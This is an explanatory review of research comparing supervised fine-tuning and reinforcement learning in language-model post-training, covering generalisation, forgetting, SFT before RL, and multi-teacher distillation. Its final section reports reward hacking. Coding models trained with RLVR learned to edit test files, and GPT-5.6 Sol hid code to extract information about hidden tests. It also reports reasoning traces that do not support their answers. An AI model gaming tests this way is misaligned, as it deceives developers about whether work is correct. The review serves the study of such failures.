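The best-known comparison of SFT and RL is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), whose title became a slogan in the field. Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In the card game GeneralPoints, the model must combine the values of four cards into an expression that equals 24, using each card once. In V-IRL, it follows written directions through city streets, choosing one action at a time.

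In the card game, models trained with the jack, queen and king all worth 10, then were tested with values of 11, 12 and 13. In navigation, they trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and were tested with relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt always stated the current rule. Other tests changed the appearance. Models trained on black suits were tested on red ones, and models trained on routes in New York were tested in other cities.

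Every run began with SFT. One copy of the resulting checkpoint then continued with SFT and another with reinforcement learning. Both used the same amount of compute.

| Test | Shared checkpoint | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
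| Red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rows for new directions give the share of single steps the model got right, and the others give the share of whole problems or routes. Reinforcement learning helped on every test and further SFT hurt on every test, but the size of the effect varied a lot. With new card values, reinforcement learning gained only three or four percentage points. In new cities, the model completed 3 of 18 routes before further training, 2 after further SFT and 14 after reinforcement learning. The test is small, but the gain from reinforcement learning is too large to put down to luck.

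The reinforcement learning set-up also let the model revise its answer after feedback from the verifier. The gain on new card values in text was 0.48 points with one verification step and 5.99 points with ten. Part of what transferred may therefore have been skill at correcting mistakes.

In the image version of the card game, reinforcement learning made the model better at reading the cards, while more SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT overfitted to the reasoning tokens, which far outnumber the tokens that name the cards. Their explanation fits the SFT loss, which weights every token equally.

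They also found that SFT was necessary. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model on the text card game, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses from which the verifier couldn't extract an answer. Too much SFT was also a problem, because reinforcement learning could not restore performance on new rules once a checkpoint had overfitted to the old rule.

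Equal compute did not mean equal data. The SFT copy kept imitating fixed demonstrations, while the other copy generated new attempts throughout training.

### Varied prompts and reasoning traces

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse under new rules and looked for its cause with a "fake" test, which stated the new rule in the prompt but scored answers by the old one. After SFT on the card game, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 71% of problems under the training rule and none under the new rules, but 68% on the fake test. The model could still play the game, but it ignored the prompt's statement of the rule, which had never changed during training.

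Lin and colleagues remedied this by giving the face cards many different values during training and stating those values in each prompt. Separately, they replaced the bare answers in the SFT data with reasoning traces.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Training rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
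| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| SFT on traces | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
| SFT on traces, varied prompts | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

Varied prompts alone were enough when face cards were worth 5, but not when they were worth 11, 12 and 13. Numbers above 10 never appeared under the original training rule, so *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* had tested a changed rule and unfamiliar arithmetic together. Traces helped with both, probably because they showed the model how to search for an expression and not only what one looks like.

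Training on traces did not always prepare a model for a changed rule. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the four moves with arbitrary symbols. A Qwen model trained on traces solved 22% of these altered puzzles, while one trained on traces with varied prompts solved all of them.

These results disprove the claim that SFT can only memorise, but they don't establish that it beats reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues did not match the two methods for data or compute, and they chose which checkpoint to report by its average score on the test conditions. Their reinforcement learning run for Llama on Sokoban solved only 43% of puzzles of the kind it had trained on, so its poor transfer is weak evidence about the method. The traces also came from a Qwen3-8B model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

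Other replies changed the training examples, the length of training or the loss. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, found that hard training examples reduced transfer in vision-language models. After they filtered the examples by difficulty, SFT transferred better than reinforcement learning and needed less compute. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that performance in other domains drops and then recovers during SFT on long traces, so a short run can understate how well SFT transfers.

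The evidence for changing the loss is weaker. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which gives less weight to improbable tokens, beat ordinary SFT by a wide margin on mathematics benchmarks, but the training data was also mathematics. Lin and colleagues found that penalties that kept the model close to its starting point helped with changed instructions, but less than varied prompts did.

### From mathematics to unrelated tasks

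Reinforcement learning usually trains on far more text than the SFT it is compared with. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other tasks, including science questions and planning. GRPO raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse, whether the solutions came from the larger Qwen3-14B or from the GRPO-trained model.

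GRPO had sampled eight rollouts per problem, though, so Hou and colleagues enlarged the SFT set. With about 39,000 correct rollouts, as many as GRPO had used, SFT performed almost as well as GRPO. It matched GRPO when they added about 98,000 rollouts with wrong final answers, which made the total number of rollouts equal. SFT then outperformed GRPO when 90% of the SFT data came from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B.

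One explanation is that a larger set contains more of the rare ways to solve a problem. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each solution and found that models trained on larger sets used the rare methods more often on other tasks and gave more correct answers.

Some of the apparent transfer is probably due to answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, the GRPO model 45.7%, and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the 1.1% score almost certainly means that the grader couldn't parse most of the answers. MMLU-Pro alone accounts for about three of the ten points that GRPO gained on average.

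Reinforcement learning doesn't always help on unrelated tasks, either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many unrelated tasks one got better while the other got worse. SFT on solutions from Qwen3-32B made Gemma worse on every unrelated task. The Qwen model trained on those solutions lost less, and on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond it beat the models trained with reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference between the two SFT models to Qwen3-32B's solutions being closer to what the smaller Qwen model would write than to what Gemma would.

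Their comparison of the two methods was very uneven. By their settings, reinforcement learning used about 1.6 million rollouts, while SFT used 40,000 demonstrations and a learning rate 50 times as high. This doesn't affect the contrast between the two students, because both had the same SFT data.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Forgetting is a fall in performance on tasks unrelated to the new one. A fair comparison of forgetting must hold the gain on the new task constant, since a model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing. To do this, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different settings and plotted the best trade-offs each method reached. The new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. Six benchmarks, including tests of common sense, knowledge and programming, measured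 the old skills.

When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, GRPO left the old skills almost unchanged, while SFT reduced them, most sharply for mathematics. Both methods used the same prompts, and the SFT solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was the KL divergence from the starting model π₀ to the trained model π, averaged over prompts from the new task:

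$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is large when training has made the starting model's usual outputs improbable. In an experiment that needed little compute, a small network was trained to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, and forgetting was measured on pictures of clothes. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

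Training on a model's own samples tends to keep this distance small, and the baker's problem shows why. Suppose the starting model multiplies 6 by 12 and reaches 27 in 40% of attempts, adds 12 six times and reaches 27 in 10%, and gets the rest wrong. Its success rate p is therefore 50%. For any distribution q that contains only correct solutions,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log\frac{1}{p}+D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big)$$

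The first term, here 0.69, is the minimum distance the model must move to always be right. The second is the distance added by changing the proportions among correct solutions. Reinforcing the model's own successes favours both methods in proportion to how often they already occur, which leads towards 80% multiplication and 20% addition, where the second term is zero. SFT on a teacher that always adds would push the model to 100% addition, for a total distance of 2.30. If the teacher always multiplied, the total would be only 0.92.

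*RL's Razor* proves that policy gradient converges to the closest model that is always correct, but under assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet. The proof measures closeness by the divergence with π₀ in the second position, as in the example above, whereas the best predictor of forgetting has π₀ in the first. The two divergences are related, and the one in the proof predicted forgetting nearly as well in the digit experiment, but the theorem doesn't fully explain the measurement.

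Another experiment separated the effect of training on the model's own samples from the effect of learning from failures. On the chemistry task, training only on the model's own newly sampled correct answers caused roughly as little forgetting as GRPO. Training on outside solutions, with wrong answers added as negative examples, caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on the source of the samples, not on the use of failures. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old skills. In the digit task, SFT on correct labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

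*Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found less forgetting after SFT on traces from a GRPO run, but the correlation it measured between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter model. Distance from the starting model helps predict forgetting, but not reliably enough to be the law that *RL's Razor* calls it.

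Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) show in *Scalpel vs. Hammer* that reinforcement learning can also make a model forget a good deal. They trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on school mathematics, either with GRPO or with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | SFT, one pass | SFT, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 35% | 40% | 32% | 42% |
| GSM8K | 80% | 78% | 73% | 56% |
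| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62% | 59% | 57% | 58% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 68% | 47% | 22% | 33% |

SFT did more damage overall, but GRPO still lowered the model's IFEval score by 21 points while raising its MATH-500 score by 5. KL divergence rose early and steeply under SFT, and slowly to a much lower level under GRPO.

SFT also changed the weights roughly 40 to 50 times as much as RL did. Its learning rate was about 50 times as high, which could explain most of that gap and some of the forgetting. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In *RL's Razor*, the SFT and RL learning rates overlapped, so they are unlikely to explain its results.

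Changing the fine-tuning loss can reduce forgetting without reinforcement learning. *GFT* (2026) did this for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and kept both its KL divergence and its old skills close to the levels GRPO produces.

Larger models have not solved the loss of old skills so far. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated SFT on chemistry with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and at every size, models that reached high accuracy on the new task lost substantial old skill. These models, and the 12- and 14-billion-parameter models tested by Cheng and colleagues, are still small compared with a model such as Beam, which has 501 billion parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open what happens at that scale.

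### Effects of the reward and of the data source

Most of these comparisons change the reward and the source of the data together. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) kept the source nearly fixed by training Qwen3-4B-Base on generated counting problems with either GRPO or SFT on the model's own correct answers, using the same prompts and verifier. On a set of mixed difficulty, both methods had 19,200 rollouts to draw on, but the study did not match training tokens or updates. Accuracy on new problems of the same kind was 67.3% before training, 69.6% after SFT and 78.8% after GRPO.

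Part of this gap comes from when the samples were drawn. On a subset of the prompts, GRPO led by 10.9 points, and three rounds of SFT, each on fresh samples from the current model, closed 3.2 points of that gap. The rest could come from GRPO's much more frequent resampling, its use of failed samples, or both. On harder problems, the length limit cut off so many of GRPO's answers that Chaudhry draws no conclusion.

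He also ran GRPO with other rewards, once each. Rewarding any clearly stated answer gave 63.7%. Random rewards gave 47.7%, well below the starting model, so training on its own samples did not stop a useless reward from making the model worse.

The gain in accuracy therefore depends on a reward for correctness, while the smaller loss of old skills comes mainly from training on the model's own samples. A model can cope with a changed rule without either if its training prompts vary enough. The two causes are harder to separate for unrelated tasks, because SFT matched reinforcement learning once it had enough suitable data, but the best of that data came mostly from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

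## How much supervised fine-tuning should come first

Developers differ widely in how much supervised fine-tuning (SFT) they give a model before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had none. OLMo-2-1B needed only eight short sums to prepare it for school arithmetic, while MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, was trained on millions of examples. The best amount depends on how often the model already succeeds, how reliable the rewards are, and how much SFT reduces the variety of the model's later attempts.

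### What a starting model needs

Reinforcement learning can't begin until the verifier can parse the model's answers, which is why every run failed when Chu and colleagues used it on their card game without SFT first.

Some of the answers must also be correct. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, work out how often. With G rollouts per problem, half of all groups contain only wrong answers when the success rate is about

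$$p^* = 1 - 2^{-1/G}$$

With groups of eight rollouts, most groups carry no signal on problems that the model solves less than 8.3% of the time. Larger groups lower this threshold, to 4.2% with 16 rollouts and 1.1% with 64, but they take more compute to sample. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used larger models for graph puzzles because their models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in 16 attempts. SFT can also raise the solve rate above the threshold, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it essential when a model can't produce enough correct samples efficiently.

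The attempts at each problem must also vary. SFT can reduce this variation, because each further pass over the same examples concentrates more of the model's probability on them. A model that writes the same solution to the baker's problem eight times gets eight identical rewards, whether the solution is right or wrong.

### Starting from an overtrained checkpoint

Aphale and Liu tested this on programming problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 examples, saved checkpoints after one to nearly six passes over the data, and trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds and evaluated the models on 40 problems. In the table, the first and last pass@10 columns come from 128 samples per problem, and the middle one from 20.

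| Passes over the SFT data | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@10 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 66.3% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 66.0% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 65.5% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 67.5% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 70.0% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

Models given more SFT scored higher before reinforcement learning but lower after it, so the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 was the worst starting point for reinforcement learning.

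The size of the effect is much less certain. During training, the best scores reached from the first and last checkpoints differed by 32.5 points, but in the evaluation with more samples, the final models differed by only 4.4 points. In that evaluation, GRPO also lowered pass@10 from every starting point. The two evaluations are hard to reconcile, and only the general direction of the effect looks dependable.

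Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to a collapse in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell from 0.227 after one pass to 0.120 after 5.8 passes. They say the rollouts in each group became too similar to provide a training signal, so learning stopped. That could explain a stall, but not why pass@1 from the last checkpoint fell to about 2% within 200 steps, since a group with zero advantages produces no gradient. They suggest that leftover optimiser momentum and weight decay caused the drop.

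Extra SFT did not hurt a stronger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. It solved 35% to 41% of the problems in one attempt before GRPO, and GRPO improved it slightly from every checkpoint, including the one with 5.8 passes of SFT. Extra SFT seems to be riskiest for models that don't often succeed to begin with.

Other studies have seen the same trade-off. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model for wireless engineering problems ended up noticeably less accurate when reinforcement learning started from the final SFT checkpoint instead of an earlier one. *PriFT* (2026) found that Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the method that gives less weight to improbable tokens, produced a better model than ordinary SFT, but that model then gained less from reinforcement learning, especially on pass@16. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models*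 (2026) used a form of SFT that keeps entropy from collapsing and got larger gains from reinforcement learning.

How long SFT should last depends on whether reinforcement learning will follow. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), training for several passes over the data helps when SFT is the last stage, but early checkpoints can be better starting points for reinforcement learning.

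### Predicting the final score

At large companies, separate teams often handle SFT and reinforcement learning, and the SFT team hands over the model with the best benchmark score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, scoring hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after GRPO. The experiments used more than a million GPU-hours.

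Two ways of raising the SFT score led to lower scores after reinforcement learning. Mistral-NeMo-12B scored higher after eight passes over its SFT data than after two, but the eight-pass version scored lower after both were trained with GRPO. A model learns the shortest examples quickly because they are closer to what it would write itself, but training on them gave a significantly lower final score than training on randomly chosen examples.

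Some repetition still helped. With the same SFT budget, two passes over half the examples usually gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after GRPO.

Kang and colleagues then looked for measurements that would predict the final score better than pass@1. They tried the SFT loss on held-out examples, which rises when a model overfits, and pass@64. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the actual result after GRPO, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

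| Measurement after SFT | Llama-3-8B, amount of SFT varied | Mistral-NeMo-12B, amount of SFT varied | Llama-3-8B, choice of examples varied | Mistral-NeMo-12B, choice of examples varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | not comparable | not comparable |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can't rank models that learned from different datasets, because part of the difference comes from the datasets themselves.

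Pass@64 can distinguish between models that have the same pass@1. Suppose one model always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves 80% of the problems half the time and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 40%, but their pass@64 scores are 40% and 80%. GRPO gets no signal from the first model and could roughly double the second one's pass@1.

Pass@1 was a poor guide to the final score in these experiments, although the correlation was still at least 0.69. In Aphale and Liu's experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the correlation was −0.75. Pass@64 would not have helped there either, because it stayed between 90% and 93% at every checkpoint. Pass@64 shows whether a model can reach an answer, but it hardly distinguishes a success rate of 5% from one of 50%, and 5% is below the threshold for groups of eight. Kang and colleagues also took each model's best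 result from several GRPO runs and checkpoints, and measured pass@64 on the same benchmarks as the final scores, so predictions for a single run or a different kind of task would probably be less accurate.

Qwen3-4B was the one model that didn't fit the pattern. SFT raised its score substantially, but its score after GRPO was no better than without SFT, and with repeated examples it was worse. Qwen3 may already have learned in pretraining what the SFT examples teach.

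### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tests how early in training reinforcement learning can work. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They applied GRPO directly to some copies of each checkpoint and trained others with SFT on one solution per problem, either alone or followed by GRPO.

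After only 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. The untrained checkpoint had eight worked examples in its prompt, so the gain didn't come just from learning the answer format. From 10 billion tokens onwards, GRPO alone beat SFT alone on pass@1 and matched SFT followed by GRPO, without training on any example solutions.

Results from the earliest checkpoints depended on the random seed. According to the companion blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the team ran four seeds on these checkpoints and reported the best one. At 4 billion tokens, a good seed and a bad one had nearly identical training rewards, but only the good one improved much on the test problems.

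On the harder MATH benchmark, GRPO improved every checkpoint but never caught up with SFT. To close the gap, Bansal and colleagues tried a model four times as large, which started from a higher score but gained no more from GRPO. They also added 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the small model's pretraining, which increased the gain considerably and brought GRPO level with SFT. With 64 rollouts per problem instead of 5, the model learned more from each problem but typically reached about the same peak.

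Pretraining data therefore seems to matter more than model size, at least at this scale. The pretraining text was also unusually good preparation because it already supplied some of what SFT normally does. A fifth of it was high-quality mathematics, and it included FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers.

Bansal and colleagues also use their results to argue against Yue and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning only concentrates probability on solutions the model already had. GRPO applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After SFT, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, so they conclude that SFT, rather than reinforcement learning, restricts exploration. But in Yue and colleagues' runs without SFT, base models overtook trained ones, often only after a hundred or more attempts per problem, so 32 attempts are too few to rule out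 the same result here. The SFT runs also made five passes over one solution per problem, which Kang and colleagues' results suggest is too many. A shorter SFT stage might have left GRPO more room to explore.

With more varied examples, about 23 solutions per problem, SFT alone beat GRPO on pass@8 and pass@32, and SFT followed by GRPO gave the best pass@1. A developer who has only one solution per problem can also run SFT and GRPO together. Averaging their updates within each training step gave a higher pass@32 than any other method limited to one solution, including SFT followed by GRPO.

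### Scarce and unreliable rewards

The experiments so far used many problems with correct reference answers. Rahman and colleagues weakened this supervision in three ways. They trained on as few as eight problems, replaced some reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, or removed reference answers altogether and rewarded either agreement with the majority of the rollouts or the model's own confidence.

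The models differed sharply when trained on eight mathematics problems. The table shows how many steps the training reward took to level off and how many percentage points two test scores had risen by then.

| Model | Steps | MATH-500 | SCP-Hard (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | +29.7 | +10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | +32.1 | +7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | +10.8 | +3.9 |

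The Llama model was the quickest to get full marks on the eight problems but learned the least that was useful elsewhere. All the models coped fairly well when up to 30% of the reference answers were wrong. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved when 70% were wrong, while Llama got worse once 50% were. Llama's training reward hardly changed as the errors increased, which suggests that the model was memorising the answers, right or wrong. Rewarding answers that matched the majority vote worked only for the Qwen models specialised in mathematics, and rewarding confidence eventually made every model collapse.

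Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, since Qwen2.5-Math had been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, Qwen also became sensitive to wrong labels. This explanation fits Shao and colleagues' finding that even random rewards improved a Qwen model.

Llama's attempts were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety was not the problem. But a language model that judged whether the reasoning supported the answer rejected many of Llama's correct answers to mathematics problems. Among the attempts with sound reasoning, Qwen's were more varied. Low entropy can therefore be a sign that a model has stopped exploring, but high entropy doesn't show that the exploration is useful.

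To test their explanation, Rahman and colleagues tried to improve Llama-3.2-3B. They continued pretraining one copy on about 52 billion tokens of mathematics and left another unchanged. They then ran SFT on both copies with the same 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions.

Only SFT on the traces led to substantial gains with eight problems or majority voting. When 70% of the labels were wrong, SFT on the traces worked only after the extra pretraining. Combining the two did best in every setting. The extra pretraining on mathematical text achieved little when followed by SFT on solutions alone.

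Both kinds of SFT taught the model to present an answer, but only SFT on the traces prepared it for weak rewards, which is further evidence against the claim that SFT mainly teaches format. The traces contained almost four times as many tokens as the solutions, so the amount of text may also have contributed. The result also limits what can be concluded from the eight short sums, because OLMo-2-1B then had thousands of problems with correct reference answers to learn from. A model needs more reasoning ability before RL when the rewards are less reliable or less plentiful.

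### Reasoning traces before SFT

Many developers now provide some of that ability before SFT begins. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training phase of 4 trillion tokens. About 5% of them, or roughly 200 billion, are synthetic reasoning data, which is about 200 times as many tokens as in Rahman and colleagues' SFT on traces. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its mid-training data also includes records of agents using tools over many steps. Lambert now groups mid-training and SFT as one stage and considers the reasoning traces in it crucial to scaling up reinforcement learning.

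Pretraining, mid-training and SFT share the same loss, so a reasoning trace teaches much the same thing in any of them. This makes experiments on "base models" harder to interpret, because when reinforcement learning succeeds without SFT, earlier training may already have taught the model what SFT would have. A developer deciding how much SFT to use needs to know what the model was already trained on, and few companies publish this in detail.

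### Many specialists and one student

The end of the training sequence has also changed. Reinforcement learning in one domain can make a model worse in another, so a single run that covers every domain has to balance them. In January 2026, MiMo-V2-Flash introduced an alternative called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. After a general SFT stage, its developers trained specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and web search, mostly with reinforcement learning. A single student model then learned from all of them.

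In ordinary distillation, the student imitates outputs that the teacher wrote. Here the student writes its own, and the specialist for that domain assigns a probability to every token. Each token's advantage is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha\,\hat{A}_{\text{outcome}}$$

The last term is the usual advantage from a verifier or other grader, and α sets its weight. Suppose the student reaches 6 × 12 in the baker's problem and writes 72, to which it gave a probability of 60% and the teacher 90%. The first term is then +0.41. If the student instead writes 62, to which it gave 30% and the teacher 3%, the first term is −2.30. This term penalizes the mistake specifically, whereas GRPO would give every token in the rollout the same advantage. Distillation also works when all the rollouts are wrong, so the student doesn't need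 the success rate that GRPO requires.

The student mostly matched its teachers, but not everywhere.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 (reinforcement learning) | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 (reinforcement learning) | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 (reinforcement learning) | 73.4 |
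| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 (SFT) | 45.4 |

In the report's own results, the student scored below the best teacher on 4 of 12 benchmarks and lost most of the possible gain on web research, which contradicts the report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all domains.

Other developers soon adopted the approach. DeepSeek trained V4's specialists with SFT and then GRPO, and distilled more than ten of them into one model. This replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for V4's predecessor. The distillation compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, not just for the token the student chose, which makes the updates less noisy. *Micius-Flash* (2026), from November, combines four teachers and compares probabilities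 individually only for each teacher's 32 most likely tokens, grouping the rest together. Other models that use multi-teacher distillation include Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models, according to Lambert.

Xiaomi's later *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a short SFT stage followed by one large reinforcement learning run across coding, tool use, design and cybersecurity. The run cost $2.6 million for the larger model and raised its score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, from 58.4 to 72.6. Distillation came afterwards, partly to add skills for which the developers couldn't design a reliable reward, such as scientific research and long game-development projects. The teachers for those skills were trained with SFT on synthetic demonstrations. They may guide the student poorly once it has strayed far from those demonstrations, so the student starts partway through a demonstration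 and writes only the next turn.

In these pipelines, RLVR is no longer the final stage. It still provides much of the training towards correct answers, but part of its effect now reaches the finished model through teachers, and DeepSeek-V4's distillation objective contains no verifier. SFT can also contribute after reinforcement learning, since some of the teachers in MiMo-V2.6's distillation stage had learned their skills through SFT. The sequence can also repeat. MiMo-V2-Flash's SFT examples came from earlier specialised models, and its developers propose training the next set of specialists from the distilled student.

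## Wrong checks, unsound reasoning and reward seeking

RLVR makes whatever the verifier accepts more probable, which isn't always what the developer wanted. A program can pass its tests without being correct. A correct answer can follow a reasoning trace that doesn't support it. A model can also learn to work out what earns reward and do that, even when the user asked for something else. None of these failures lowers the training reward, so developers have to look for them in other ways.

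### Programs that pass weak tests

Suppose the baker's problem becomes a programming task. The model must write a function that takes the number of trays, the rolls per tray and the rolls sold, and returns the number of rolls left. The verifier runs two tests, checking that inputs of 6, 12 and 45 return 27 and that inputs of 1, 12 and 0 return 12. A function that returns 27 whenever there are six trays and 12 otherwise passes both tests but is wrong for almost all other inputs.

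Weak tests do the most damage on hard problems, where correct solutions are rare. If a model writes a correct function in 20% of attempts and an incorrect one that passes the tests in 5%, RLVR reinforces both equally. If their ratio stays the same until every attempt passes, 20% of the model's functions will be incorrect. If only 1% of attempts had been correct at the start, 83% would end up incorrect, although the measured success rate would be 100% in both cases.

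Some shortcuts work on every problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes two models that Redwood Research trained with RLVR on coding tasks. The verifier accepted any solution that passed the unit tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. This fault in the verifier is more serious than the wrong reference answers in Rahman and colleagues' experiments, because each wrong answer affected only one problem.

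Developers can add test cases and put the test files out of the model's reach, but this only prevents the exploits they know about. When the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions for a task, and the code revealed information about the task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

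### Traces that don't support their answers

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure two properties of a reasoning trace. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) concerns whether the model's answer depends on the trace. They cut the trace off after each token, make the model answer at once, and record the probability it gives to the answer it originally reached:

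$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

Here p_k is that probability after the first k of the trace's T tokens. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is zero when two probabilities are equal and reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69, when one is 0 and the other is 1. A model that gives 27 a probability of 10% for the first half of the trace and 90% after that has a CIR of about 0.18. The CIR is zero if the probability is 90% throughout.

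Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two replies agree and 0 otherwise. The trace "6 × 12 = 72, 72 − 45 =" should score 1 because the calculation can be finished without seeing the question, while "Find the total, then subtract the rolls sold" should score 0 because it leaves out the numbers.

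Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is sound. The nonsensical rollout that subtracts 6 + 12 from 45 could score well on both, because its answer follows from its written steps. Catching that error requires a judge that checks the steps, like the one Wen and colleagues used. CIR also rises if a long preamble comes before the decisive step, since it averages over every position in the trace.

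Yu and colleagues trained small models with RLVR on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles with rule-based checks. In their main experiments, on Qwen2.5-3B, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, the final CIR was below 0.1, meaning the model had more or less settled on its answer before writing the trace. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the others.

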